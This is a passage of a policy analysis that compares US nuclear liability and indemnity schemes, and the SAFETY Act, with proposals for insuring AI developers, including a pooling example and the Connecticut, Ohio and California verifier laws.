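The cover may also end once the reactor is used commercially. The Department told applicants that the programme is for research and does not demonstrate reactors for commercial use, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs*. Antares' chief executive, Jordan Bramble, has said that the goal of a reactor is to sell electricity to customers. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance considers such sales an unresolved question for both the Department and the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory has asked Congress to clarify the boundary, and suggested excluding the NRC only where a reactor will not sell power or other products to anyone except the Department.

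The pilot companies have avoided NRC licensing, but they still need the Department's permission. Antares had to submit a safety analysis, which the Department approved in January before the reactor was assembled. Since the Department can refuse, this is close to licensing in the strict sense. The programme therefore shows that the agency granting the indemnity can do the safety review itself, but it is weak evidence that a contract can replace the review.

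### AI companies that work for the government

The federal government deals with frontier developers through defence contracts, partnerships with national laboratories, and testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. It is unclear whether any of these agreements contains an indemnity, and finding out would require reading the terms of each one.

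Section 170(d) itself would protect a developer only in a nuclear accident. If a model advising operators at a national laboratory contributed to a radioactive leak, its developer would have the same protection as the airline. If the model instead helped an intruder shut down a nearby hospital's computers, the section would not cover the damage.

For risks that aren't nuclear, the Department normally expects contractors, apart from those that manage its sites, to buy their own liability insurance. The head of the agency or a delegate can agree to indemnify a contractor against an uninsured risk, but the promise depends on Congress having provided the money. For a fixed-price contract, the amount of the indemnity should normally match the insurance that the company carries for similar risks in its other business. For OpenAI, that would pay for only a small part of the chemical-plant accident.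 A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, also lets agencies indemnify contractors but doesn't require them to, so an AI developer would have to negotiate for the indemnity that a nuclear contractor gets automatically.

Congress could remove the need to bargain by requiring agencies to indemnify AI contractors, as the Department of Energy does its nuclear contractors. This would be fairly simple for government work. If the Army used an AI model to route fuel deliveries and the system caused an explosion, a single indemnity would cover the developer, the cloud company and the firm that adapted the model, whatever their size. Adverse selection would be less of a problem than in a voluntary insurance pool, because the government chooses its contractors. But taxpayers would bear the cost, since no one covered would pay premiums.

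An indemnity like the Department's would not help the neighbours of the chemical plants, because the company that ran the system was a private customer. It would not matter that the developer also had an Army contract, or even that the Army used the same model. When the Department sells radioactive material, its indemnity likewise excludes the buyer's later commercial activities, unless the accident results from something done under the contract, such as defective packaging. Cotter Corporation has challenged this limit in court. It wanted the government to cover its costs from lawsuits over radioactive waste it had acquired for its own business, arguing that a government contractor had originally produced the waste. The Department replied that the connection was too remote.

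The same dispute would be harder to resolve for AI. Suppose a developer gives its model extra training for the Army, the training introduces a fault, and the developer then sells the improved model to everyone. If the fault later causes an explosion at a chemical plant, the developer could argue that its work for the Army was the equivalent of the defective packaging. Nobody can easily separate what a model learned under one contract from what it learned elsewhere, so a court might have to extend coverage to almost all of the developer's business or to none of it.

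The reactor pilot suggests a way to bring in more firms, because its agreements involve no government funding. An agency could sign an unpaid agreement with each frontier developer, offering an indemnity in return for early access to its models. The signatories would make up the list of members that a coverage scheme needs. If the indemnity were interpreted as it is in the nuclear case, however, it would cover testing but not commercial release, when most of the public's exposure begins. To extend it further, the government would have to treat a company's ordinary sales as work done on its behalf. The pilot reactors will face the same difficulty when they start selling electricity.

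Developers could also decline to sign. A company that publishes a free model from abroad would have little reason to accept safety rules and fines in exchange for protection from American lawsuits it may never have to answer. A US developer with mostly commercial revenue could refuse strict terms, whereas a company that runs a weapons site has no other customer for that work. Congress could make the agreement compulsory for every frontier developer, but the statute's definition of that term would then determine who was covered, and the contract would add little beyond the indemnity terms.

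## Nuclear firms below the threshold or without a licence

NuScale Power, an American reactor company, has designed a power plant with up to six small reactors in one pool of water. Each reactor would generate 77 megawatts of electricity, for a total of up to 462. Vogtle Unit 4 belongs to the industry pool because its capacity is above 100 megawatts. A NuScale plant would not, because Congress applied the 100-megawatt threshold to each reactor separately. The owners of each plant would pay nothing towards an accident at the other.

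Some nuclear firms also fall outside the main scheme because they hold a type of NRC licence that carries no indemnity, or have no nuclear licence at all. Most AI companies would be in a similar position under a scheme built around a few frontier developers.

### Reactors under 100 megawatts

The owner of a small reactor must still buy insurance, but much less of it. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, the owner multiplies the reactor's heat output in kilowatts by $185, and then by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how many people live nearby and how close they are to the plant. The required amount cannot be lower than $4.5 million or higher than $74 million.

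A NuScale reactor would produce 250 megawatts of heat, so the formula gives about $46 million in a thinly populated area and the $74 million ceiling where the population factor is 1.6. According to the Congressional Research Service, one policy would cover all six reactors.

Once a $74 million policy runs out, the federal indemnity would pay up to another $486 million, for a total of $560 million, the limit on liability. In return, the owner pays an annual fee of $30 per megawatt of heat, or $45,000 for six reactors. That is about 4 percent of ANI's premium for a large plant with one reactor. Some discount makes sense because ANI pays from the first dollar and the government pays only after the policy has run out, but the federal fee looks nominal. Universities get even better terms, since they need no insurance for their teaching reactors and the NRC still signs an indemnity agreement with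 them.

If a NuScale plant had an accident that did $4 billion of damage, the victims would share $560 million, or 14 cents for each dollar lost, until Congress voted for more. After the same accident at Vogtle, the pool would pay victims in full. A small reactor is less likely to do that much damage because it holds less radioactive material, which is the main argument for the lower requirement.

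Congress lets the owner of a plant with several reactors count them as one if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. There is no rule for adding together the capacities of reactors under 100 megawatts.

| Plant | Counts in the pool as | Most it could owe after an accident elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Six reactors of 77 megawatts | nothing | nothing |
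| Six reactors of 120 megawatts | one reactor | $165.9 million |
| Six large reactors | six reactors | $995.6 million |

The amounts include the 5 percent surcharge. Grouping reactors can therefore reduce what an owner owes, but it cannot bring an owner into the pool. A plant with six 99-megawatt reactors would owe nothing, while one with six 100-megawatt reactors would owe a full share.

In December 2011, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff called this a "potential inequity" and asked whether the cover at such a plant would be enough to pay every claim, according to the NRC's *Resolved Policy Issues*. Ten years later the Commission recommended no change to the Act and closed the issue. In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service still described the NRC as studying options for increasing coverage of reactors below 100 megawatts.

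*SMR Financial Protection*, an industry presentation from the early debate, warned that rules written for large reactors could lead to "over-insurance" of small ones. A 2011 industry *Position Paper* conceded that the rules already took account of several features of small reactors. The R Street Institute (2019), a think tank, cited a study commissioned by the American Nuclear Society which concluded that advanced small reactors should not have to pay for accidents at large plants. It also argued against basing coverage on power level at all.

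If small reactors are safer, their owners could reasonably be charged a smaller share, but safety is a weak reason to charge them nothing. It is an even weaker reason when six reactors sit in the same pool of water, because one earthquake could damage them all. The present rule mostly shifts the cost of a serious accident from the industry to taxpayers and victims.

### Microreactors

The NRC is now preparing to license reactors far smaller than NuScale's, in much greater numbers. On 1 May 2026 it proposed rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. One application could cover any number of reactors of essentially the same design at several sites, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Power Magazine reported that the review for an operating licence could shrink to six to twelve months. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory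 framework* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said Part 57 is meant for reactors of 100 megawatts or less, although the proposal does not state this limit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2026) proposal would change little about liability. It would add Part 57 licences to those that carry a duty to insure and leave the dollar amounts as they are. For a microreactor that produces 20 megawatts of heat in a remote place, the formula for required insurance gives $3.7 million, so the $4.5 million minimum would apply. The government would promise to cover roughly another $500 million.

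That promise applies to each accident. If a company put one of these reactors at each of a hundred sites, its policies would total $450 million and the federal promises about $50 billion. A hundred unrelated accidents are very unlikely, but a fault in a shared design could affect many sites at once, as could a fault in a widely used AI model.

Even the small policies may be hard to buy. Rispoli (2026), in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, expects that access to insurance, rather than reactor design, may determine how fast small reactors spread. He is an insurance broker and benefits when developers worry about this, but only a few insurers do sell nuclear cover.

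The small-reactor tier is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a firm below the threshold can stay in the scheme. Congress could require a small developer to carry a modest policy and have the government or the larger developers cover the next layer. The threshold would need to apply to the total that a company and its affiliates train. If it applied to each model, a company could train several models just below it, as a utility can build six 99-megawatt reactors.

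### Licences that carry no indemnity

A uranium enrichment plant needs an NRC licence, just as a reactor does. But section 193 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1990, excludes enrichment plants built after that date from the Price-Anderson scheme, so their neighbours cannot claim from its pool. The NRC must still require liability insurance in an amount it considers appropriate, and the company must prove it has the policy before it gets the licence. The policy must cover injuries from chemicals as well as radiation, which matters because the uranium compound these plants process is highly toxic.

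An enrichment plant has no cover beyond its insurance. Suppose the NRC had required $300 million of insurance and an accident did $4 billion of damage. The neighbours would collect $300 million from the insurer and could pursue the company for the rest until it went bankrupt. They could also sue the firm that made a faulty pipe, which would have to defend itself and pay with its own money. No one's liability would be capped. The neighbours' position is therefore much closer to that of the chemical plants' neighbours in the AI example than to that of people living near Vogtle.

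By contrast, a company whose plant holds at least five kilograms of plutonium or processes at least one kilogram needs $200 million of financial protection, and the NRC then signs an indemnity agreement with it.

Part 140 does not require most NRC licence holders to buy insurance, and it does not give them an indemnity. They include hospitals, universities and oil-drilling companies, which use radioactive sources under licences to handle nuclear material. For most of them the risk is small, and their state's ordinary injury law is probably enough.

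| Activity | Insurance required under Part 140 | Who pays next | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor of 100 megawatts or more | $500 million | the industry pool | about $16.3 billion |
| Power reactor under 100 megawatts | $1 million to $74 million | the government, up to about $500 million | at most $560 million |
| Plutonium plant | $200 million | the government, up to $360 million | $560 million |
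| New enrichment plant | the amount the NRC chooses | nobody | none |
| Hospital with radioactive sources | none | nobody | none |

Fusion companies belong in the last row. Part 140 defines a nuclear reactor as a device that sustains "nuclear fission in a self-supporting chain reaction". Fusion machines join light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, so they aren't reactors under this definition, however much electricity they generate. In 2023 the NRC decided to regulate them much as it regulates particle accelerators, through licences for the radioactive by-products they use and create. Congress confirmed that approach in the ADVANCE Act the following year.

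The decision not to require reactor licences for fusion machines made sense for safety because a fusion machine cannot have a runaway chain reaction. The companies also wanted to avoid a reactor licence, which takes years to get. But the decision left fusion plants outside the nuclear liability system. A fusion plant as large as Vogtle Unit 4 would have no duty to insure under Part 140, no indemnity, no pool and no limit on what it might owe, and its suppliers would have no protection. A 20-megawatt microreactor could do far less damage than Vogtle, but it would have a duty to insure, indemnity, a limit on liability and protection for its suppliers, though no pool.

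Legislators could easily make the same mistake with AI. The thresholds in existing AI laws mostly determine who must publish safety documents or report incidents. If Congress reused one for a coverage scheme, a number chosen for paperwork would determine whether accident victims get paid. Companies would also have a reason to argue for the lighter category, and the future victims, who would be most affected, would not be there to object. As with the enrichment plants, Congress could also create an AI licence, attach an insurance requirement and stop there, leaving developers with permission to operate and a policy far too small for a disaster.

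### Suing a firm that has no indemnity agreement

Some firms that cause radiation injuries have never signed an agreement with the NRC or the Department of Energy. Courts have mostly concluded that part of the Price-Anderson Act still applies to them.

In 1988 Congress created a federal right to sue called the public liability action. It covers "any legal liability arising out of or resulting from a nuclear incident", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995). Congress also applied it to past accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island. Judges still take most of the rules for deciding the case from state law. But the victim generally loses the separate state claim, according to 2002 testimony to the U.S. Senate.

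In *Gilberg v. Stepan* (1998), a case about thorium from a chemical works, a federal court in New Jersey concluded that a "nuclear incident" had to involve a place covered by an indemnity agreement. The defendants had no agreement for the site, so there was no federal claim and the case belonged in state court. This reading reflects the sensible idea that a victim who has no fund to claim from should keep the rights the fund was meant to replace.

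The Third Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in New Jersey, took the other view in *Estate of Ware v. Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania* (2017). Jeffrey Ware, a researcher at the university who worked with radiation, died of brain cancer at 47. His widow, Barbara Boyer, sued in a Pennsylvania court for negligence, fraud and other wrongs. The university and the research institute that had funded his work moved the case to federal court by arguing that the Act covered it (U.S. Supreme Court, *Petition for Writ of Cert. Appendix*, 2018).

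The appeals court agreed with them. According to Justia's summary of the holding in *Estate of Ware v. Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania* (2017), the Act gives federal courts jurisdiction over a broad set of claims about physical harm from nuclear radiation and isn't confined to power plants. The university had a licence to handle radioactive material but was not part of the insurance pool.

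This probably cost Boyer the case. Under the federal claim, the court judged the university's conduct by the federal limits on workers' radiation exposure. Ware's exposure was much lower than those limits (FindLaw, *Estate of Ware v. Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania*, 2017), so the university won without a trial. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury might have asked whether the university had been reasonably careful, and could have found a breach even at a dose below the federal limits. The university got a federal defence from a scheme it had contributed nothing to. If Boyer had won, she would have had to collect from the university and its own insurers.

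Other appeals courts have applied the Act broadly. In *Matthews v. Centrus Energy* (2021), people living near an enrichment plant in southern Ohio brought only state claims, and the Sixth Circuit held that the federal action had displaced them. This is weaker evidence about firms outside the scheme, because the government owned the plant and its operators had contracts with the Department of Energy. *In re Cotter* (2022) is more direct, because the Eighth Circuit held that federal courts can hear a claim about a nuclear incident whether or not the defendant has an indemnity agreement. According to Midpage's *Estate of Ware v. Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania* (2017), the Third Circuit relied on several decisions, including one in which the Ninth Circuit applied the Act to a workplace exposure to caesium-137.

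These courts followed the statute's definition of a nuclear incident, which covers "any occurrence" that causes certain kinds of harm through nuclear material and does not mention a licence. *Gilberg* reaches the fairer result for victims, but Congress would have to write that result into the Act.

None of these rulings provides money to pay victims. For the government to pay, someone must have an indemnity agreement, although it need not be the firm that the victims sue. Cotter, the company in the Eighth Circuit's case, has also pursued a claim against the government over the waste it acquired. On 10 February 2025 the Federal Circuit accepted its reading of the Act, under which a company could use the indemnity in a government contract it had not signed, as K&L Gates' *Expanded Interpretation of Price-Anderson Act Is Another Positive Sign* (2025) explains.

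According to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Broadly Interprets Indemnity Provisions in the Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the court relied on the same broad definition of "person indemnified" that protects the valve maker at Vogtle, and thought the lower court had read it too narrowly. Cotter qualified because a company further back in the chain had contracted with the government. If the waste had come from a business with no such contract, Cotter could still have been sued in federal court but would have had no indemnity.

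Small AI developers could be covered or not, depending on whether the model they build on comes from a member of the pool. If Congress also copied the 1988 wording and created a federal claim for any harm from an AI system, people harmed by a firm without a member's cover would be worse off than they are today, because they would lose their state claims and still have no fund. Congress could avoid this by replacing state claims only for accidents that a member's coverage would pay for.

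### A pool for suppliers that nobody had listed

Suppose a pump made in Ohio fails at a reactor in Japan and causes a serious accident. Japanese law determines who pays first. If that money isn't enough, other members of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since April 2015, contribute to an international fund. The United States is a member, and its share would come from the Treasury.

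Congress decided in 2007 that American nuclear suppliers should repay all of it. Section 934 of that year's energy act requires "each nuclear supplier" to join a pool and pay a retrospective premium after an accident abroad that triggers the fund. Congress saw this as a fair exchange, because the convention protects suppliers from open-ended lawsuits in other countries. The U.S. Code required the Department of Energy to write the formula for dividing the bill within three years, by December 2010.

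Unlike the NRC, the Department had no list of its pool's members. Suppliers include uranium traders, engineering firms and component makers, which do not need a reactor licence to sell their goods abroad. The Department also could not charge them all the same premium, because Congress had told it to set each premium according to risk.

In December 2014 the Department of Energy proposed a rule under which suppliers would report their nuclear exports and the Department would calculate their shares. It would base each share on either the risk of the particular goods or services the supplier had sold or the risk of the part of the nuclear industry that had bought them. According to the Department's *Section 934 Report* (2018), companies disputed its estimates of how many suppliers the rule would cover and which ones, questioned the technical basis for the risk scores, and complained that no company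 could predict what it might owe.

The Department then tried to identify the suppliers. It asked other federal agencies for export data, and in August 2016 it published a draft form for companies to supply the information the agencies lacked. Companies replied that the form was burdensome and that the Department still had the number of suppliers wrong. Some thought it might be impossible to write a rule that was simple, predictable and fair to everyone.

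The industry wanted a broad exception for small suppliers and a maximum payment for everyone else. The Department pointed out that suppliers together must repay the whole US contribution, so a cap for one company raises the bill for the others. An exemption has the same effect. A company could not know its share until the Department knew which other companies were in the pool, and the Department could not find that out without the reports that the companies were resisting.

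In February 2018 the Department of Energy told Congress that it had put the form on hold to reduce the burden on industry. It planned to get the data from other sources and then publish a revised proposal. It also rejected the industry's request to amend the law. In February 2025 the Congressional Research Service described the formula as still under development, and as of May 2025 the Department's public record of the rule listed nothing newer than the 2018 report. Morgan Lewis' *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Creates Holistic Strategy* (2025) reports that Congress passed a defence act in December 2025 that promotes the convention to other countries, so Congress is still interested in the system that the pool was supposed to pay for.

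Sixteen years after the deadline, there is no sign of a final rule. If an accident abroad triggered the fund tomorrow, the United States would owe its contribution, but the Department would have no formula for recovering the money from the industry. Taxpayers would bear a cost that Congress meant the industry to pay. Victims would not lose out, because the convention requires the government to pay regardless.

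The lack of a supplier list explains only part of the delay. Even if the Department had known every supplier's name, it would have had to decide whether a pump is riskier than a uranium shipment, and the companies would have fought over the answer. There has also been little pressure to finish, since the pool is not needed until a large accident happens abroad. But the Department spent years arguing about which companies were in the pool, which the NRC has never had to do with reactors.

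Congress could also have avoided that argument without licensing, by requiring suppliers to register in the 2007 act and charging them a flat fee or a percentage of their export sales. That would have been cruder than a formula based on risk, but it would probably have produced a working pool. Registration would be just as useful for an AI pool, because nobody has a full list of the companies that fine-tune models or build products on them, and their number changes every week. Billing each of them for its share of the risk would run into the Department's problems on a larger scale. It would be easier to collect premiums from the few large developers, which can pass the cost on in their prices, and let the small firms share the cover without paying into the pool.

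## SAFETY Act designation

Companies have to apply for protection under the SAFETY Act (Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act). This avoids the problem the Department of Energy had when it could not work out which companies belonged in its supplier pool. Congress passed the Act in 2002, when makers of security equipment feared that lawsuits over one missed bomb could ruin them. A company that sells anti-terrorism technology can ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to limit its liability after an attack, and in return it has to carry insurance. A competitor can sell the same product without applying, but it faces ordinary lawsuits. CSIS cites the Act as a precedent for giving legal protection to AI systems that pass an outside check.

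### What DHS approves

DHS approves a particular product or service rather than the company behind it. DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists the whole security programme at Petco Park, a baseball stadium in San Diego, as approved on 1 May 2026 for five years.

Under the Act, DHS looks for evidence that the technology works, such as earlier use by the US government or scientific studies, and checks that it is ready to deploy. DHS also weighs whether the seller's possible liability is extraordinarily large or impossible to estimate, whether the seller would probably keep the technology off the market without the Act's protection, and how much danger the public would then face.

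Frontier developers would struggle to show that need, because they already sell their models without any protection. Their models also differ from a metal detector, which reduces a danger that somebody else creates. The AI system in the chemical-plant accident caused the explosion. The comparison is closer for misuse, since safeguards that stop a model from helping a terrorist work much like a metal detector. The Act could probably cover an AI system built to spot weapons in a crowd. A general-purpose model is a poor fit, because the Act covers only technology designed, modified or bought for the specific purpose of countering terrorism.

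Approval has two levels. Designation limits the seller's liability. Certification also gives the seller the government contractor defence, which normally shields companies that build to the government's specifications. *The SAFETY Act*, by the security company MCA, calls this the highest level of protection. Before certifying a technology, DHS reviews its design and decides whether it is safe and will perform as intended. Unless the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to DHS, a court must then presume that the defence applies, so a certified seller could owe nothing.

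DHS also has a quicker route for whole categories of technology through "block" designations and certifications, as PSPA's *Safety Act Designation* explains. An AI regulator with many similar products to review might want something like it.

DHS had made 240 SAFETY Act awards by the end of 2008, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009). The total has since passed 1,000. SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends* describes the 1,000-plus awards as technologies "currently approved", but awards last five years, so the figure probably counts every award since the programme began.

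### What the seller owes, and to whom

DHS decides how much insurance each seller must carry. It cannot require more than is reasonably available from private insurers at prices that do not unreasonably distort the price of the product. The required amount also caps what the seller can owe for one attack. Victims cannot win punitive damages, and courts reduce their awards by other compensation they receive for the same injury.

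The SAFETY Act provides no industry pool or government indemnity above the seller's insurance. If DHS required $50 million of insurance for a detector, and an attacker got past the detector and did $4 billion of damage, victims could collect at most $50 million from the seller. That is a little over one cent per dollar lost, compared with 14 cents at a NuScale plant.

The Act also replaces the usual lawsuits over the detector with a single federal claim that only federal courts can hear. Judges decide it mostly under state law, as they do in nuclear cases. But DHS's regulations let victims bring the claim only against the seller, so they cannot sue the stadium that bought the detector or the company that made its sensor over the detector's failure.

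The SAFETY Act uses legal channelling, so victims cannot sue the sensor maker, whereas they could sue the valve maker at Vogtle. This bargain is harsher for victims, who lose defendants that might have had money and get a small insurance policy in exchange. The regulations plainly state that only the seller can be sued, but the Act itself refers to claims for injuries that sellers cause, and a court might not read that as barring claims against others.

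### The Las Vegas lawsuits

In October 2017 a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel fired into the crowd at a music festival in Las Vegas and killed dozens of people. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival ground, and had hired Contemporary Services Corporation, a security company with SAFETY Act approval, to guard the festival. In July 2018 MGM sued the survivors and asked federal courts to declare that the survivors could not sue MGM. It argued that it shared the security company's protection "by extension", according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). The insurance and claims association CLM explained that, under MGM's theory, the survivors could sue only the security company.

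ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* reported that Brian Finch, a lawyer at Pillsbury, called MGM's suit the first test of the Act in the 15 years since Congress passed it, and thought MGM was wrong. The biggest obstacle was that the Act's protection starts only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism. According to the law firm Venable (2018), the Secretary had not done so for this shooting or any other mass shooting. In its complaint, MGM Resorts (2018) wrote instead of "mass violence", which is not the Act's term. Many survivors also blamed the hotel, where the gunman had taken his rifles up to his room, while the security company had been guarding the festival.

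MGM settled in 2019 for up to $800 million, before any court had ruled on its argument. No court appears to have applied the liability limit or decided which firms besides the seller it protects. Neither an insurer nor a company deciding whether to apply could be sure what the protection is worth.

An AI law could easily copy this weakness by requiring an official to declare an "AI catastrophe" before coverage applies. By contrast, a reactor's insurance and the industry pool pay whether or not the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

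### Who would join a voluntary pool

Each company with SAFETY Act approval buys its own insurance rather than sharing losses with the others, so one seller's carelessness does not directly raise a rival's insurance costs. The Act's thousand awards show that firms will apply for a limit on their liability, but they are weak evidence that competing AI developers would volunteer to share losses.

Suppose three developers could each cause an accident costing $1 billion, and the chance in any year is 1 percent for developer A, 2.5 percent for B and 5.5 percent for C. The expected annual cost is $10 million for A, $25 million for B and $55 million for C, an average of $30 million. A pool that cannot tell them apart charges each one $30 million. Companies will usually pay extra to get rid of a large risk, so assume that these would pay up to 30 percent above their expected cost. Cover is then worth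 $13 million to A, $32.5 million to B and $71.5 million to C.

| Premium | Who joins | Pool collects | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | B and C | $60 million | $80 million |
| $40 million | C | $40 million | $55 million |
| $55 million | C | $55 million | $55 million |

A never joins, because the premium is more than twice what cover is worth to it. Without A, the pool loses money and raises the premium to $40 million, so B leaves. At $55 million the pool breaks even, but C is its only member and is in effect insuring itself. A and B together account for 3.5 of every 9 expected accidents, and their victims would have no claim on the pool.

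This example assumes that each developer knows its own risk. If C underestimated its risk, as Trout fears the leading developers will, and thought it was as low as A's, it would also refuse to pay $30 million. B would be the only member, and the pool would make money every year while the most dangerous developer stayed outside.

The possibility of bankruptcy lowers what cover is worth to developers. If each developer had only $300 million to lose, a $1 billion accident would cost it $300 million and the victims would bear the rest. Cover would then be worth about $21 million to C and less to the others, so none of them would pay $30 million for it. The law professor Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues more generally that developers have little reason to insure against losses that would bankrupt them anyway.

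### Keeping the safest developer in

The obvious fix is to charge each developer for its own risk. If A pays $10 million, B $25 million and C $55 million, all three join, even with some room to add the insurer's costs. This assumes that each developer could pay for the whole loss itself. If each had only $300 million, none would join even at these prices. The insurer also has to be able to tell the developers apart. If it suspects A is safe but can't confirm it, and so charges A $20 million, A won't join.

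According to CSIS, the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers cannot see how their customers use it. But CSIS is mostly describing ordinary businesses that use another company's model, and it notes that companies that control their own models are easier to insure. Weil thinks insurers could set premiums for frontier developers based on the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely a model is deployed. They would charge more for whatever they could not assess, which would give developers a reason to be open.

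That seems plausible for moderate losses. Weil concedes that it works much less well for extreme losses, because an insurer cannot lose more than its capital and so has little reason to price a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

Another possibility is an eligibility test, as in the SAFETY Act. If an examiner rejected C, the average expected cost would fall to $17.5 million. A would still stay out at that price, so the test would also need some risk-based pricing. C would keep training models, because being denied a voluntary benefit does not stop a developer from operating. A detector that fails the SAFETY Act's test probably loses customers, which makes the public safer, but a developer that fails may still have plenty of customers, and its victims would lack cover.

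The sponsors could instead make membership valuable enough that everyone joins. In the example, A would join at $30 million if membership brought it another $17 million a year in benefits. A limit on liability might be worth that much, but it takes claims away from victims, and C gets it too. The government could offer something that takes less from victims, such as access to federal contracts.

Several AI proposals include compulsory insurance, which would keep A in the pool and allow the pool to survive. But a flat price of $30 million would still penalize caution, because A would pay three times its expected cost and C would pay just over half of its own.

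### Voluntary verification in three states

Risk-based prices and eligibility tests both require someone who can tell C from A. Several legislatures want to give this job to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private, government-approved bodies that check AI systems against safety standards. Fathom, a nonprofit that also funded the CSIS report, developed the IVO model. Connecticut and California have passed laws based on versions of it, and Ohio has a bill.

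Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant has to name the harms it will check for, define an acceptable level of risk and explain how it will measure that risk.

Verification gives a developer a modest benefit in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The developer can present it as evidence if the state approved the verifier to assess that kind of harm, but the Act does not specify how much weight a jury should give it. A developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. Verifiers must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material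 change to its training data or intended use. The software firm's fine-tuning in the chemical-plant example would probably trigger a new assessment.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would give developers much more protection from liability. The state attorney general would license verifiers. If a verified system caused an injury of the kind the verifier had checked for, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. The victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct listed in the bill, and would also have to show that the misconduct caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, deceiving the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and breaking a commitment made to obtain verification.

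Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. If a verifier had cleared the system in the chemical plants for industrial accidents, and the developer had been careless but honest, the neighbours would probably lose unless the carelessness also broke a commitment to the verifier. The presumption seems to protect the chemical company too, because it depends on whether the system was verified, not on who asked for verification.

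The presumption in Ohio's *House Bill 628* resembles SAFETY Act certification, but the bill would leave the review to a private body and would not require insurance. The Ohio House of Representatives lists committee hearings on the bill in March 2026, and according to CSIS it was still in committee in early August.

California considered a stronger reward but dropped it. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm from certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In July 2026, Weil was still discussing a version with a liability shield and wrote that the bill had failed for the session. The legislature then passed a different version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September.

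The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies whatever the audit's result, so a victim might be able to use a critical audit against the developer. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency, which designates the verifiers, has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

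| | Connecticut (law) | Ohio (bill) | California (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Benefit in an injury lawsuit | Developer can present its verification | Court presumes no liability | Audit is relevant evidence |
| Limit on damages | None | None | None |
| Required insurance | None | None | None |

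A developer that stays out breaks no rule in any of the three states. It risks only an ordinary lawsuit without the extra evidence or, in Ohio, the presumption. Foreign companies with no American assets would have little reason to take part. None of the measures sets a size threshold, so small firms can join, but the software firm might not be able to afford the fee.

Private insurers could apply more pressure than the states do. According to CSIS, the specialist AI insurer AIUC already requires certification against its own standard, with quarterly tests, as a condition of cover. CSIS also suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for verified systems, so companies that skipped verification would pay more for insurance.

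### Who chooses the verifier

The developer would normally choose and pay its verifier. Weil expects this to favour lenient verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, securities issuers could shop around among credit-rating agencies for a good rating, and the agencies needed their business. A verifier that depends on repeat customers would be similarly tempted to be lenient. A liability shield adds to the problem because developers would put their effort into earning it, even where other precautions would prevent more harm.

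Supporters answer that the state can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Weil replies that the state would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgements, and that it turned to private verifiers because it lacked that expertise. He would rather have insurers do the checking, since they pay when they get it wrong.

CSIS accepts that the danger is real but argues that the IVO measures guard against it. It says that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would operate under a public licence. That is slightly too strong, because the Securities and Exchange Commission began registering rating agencies in 2007, but Congress had barred it from regulating how they reached their ratings. The comparison still supports CSIS's argument, because Ohio's attorney general would have to find every part of a verifier's plan adequate before licensing it for the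 risks it covers.

The reply is weaker on conflicts of interest. CSIS claims that the Connecticut and Ohio measures both forbid verifiers' staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they verify, but neither text contains that ban. Ohio's ban applies to members of a state advisory council, and the attorney general would write the conflict rules for verifiers later. Connecticut asks applicants to describe their policies for avoiding conflicts. California goes further than Connecticut by prohibiting fees that depend on the result, but a verifier could still be lenient with a client in order to be hired again.

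Ohio's bill gives verifiers one strong reason to be careful. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had cleared caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest required a chance to fix the problem first. In Connecticut, revocation is optional and the harm must also reveal a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Both sanctions apply only after harm has occurred, and neither makes the verifier compensate the victim.

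Weil's objection is therefore most serious for Ohio, where a lenient verifier could sell something close to immunity. In California a weak audit would give less protection, because the victim's lawyer could attack it in front of the jury. Under the SAFETY Act, applicants can't shop for a lenient verifier because they all go to DHS, but a federal equivalent for AI would need a government body able to judge frontier models.

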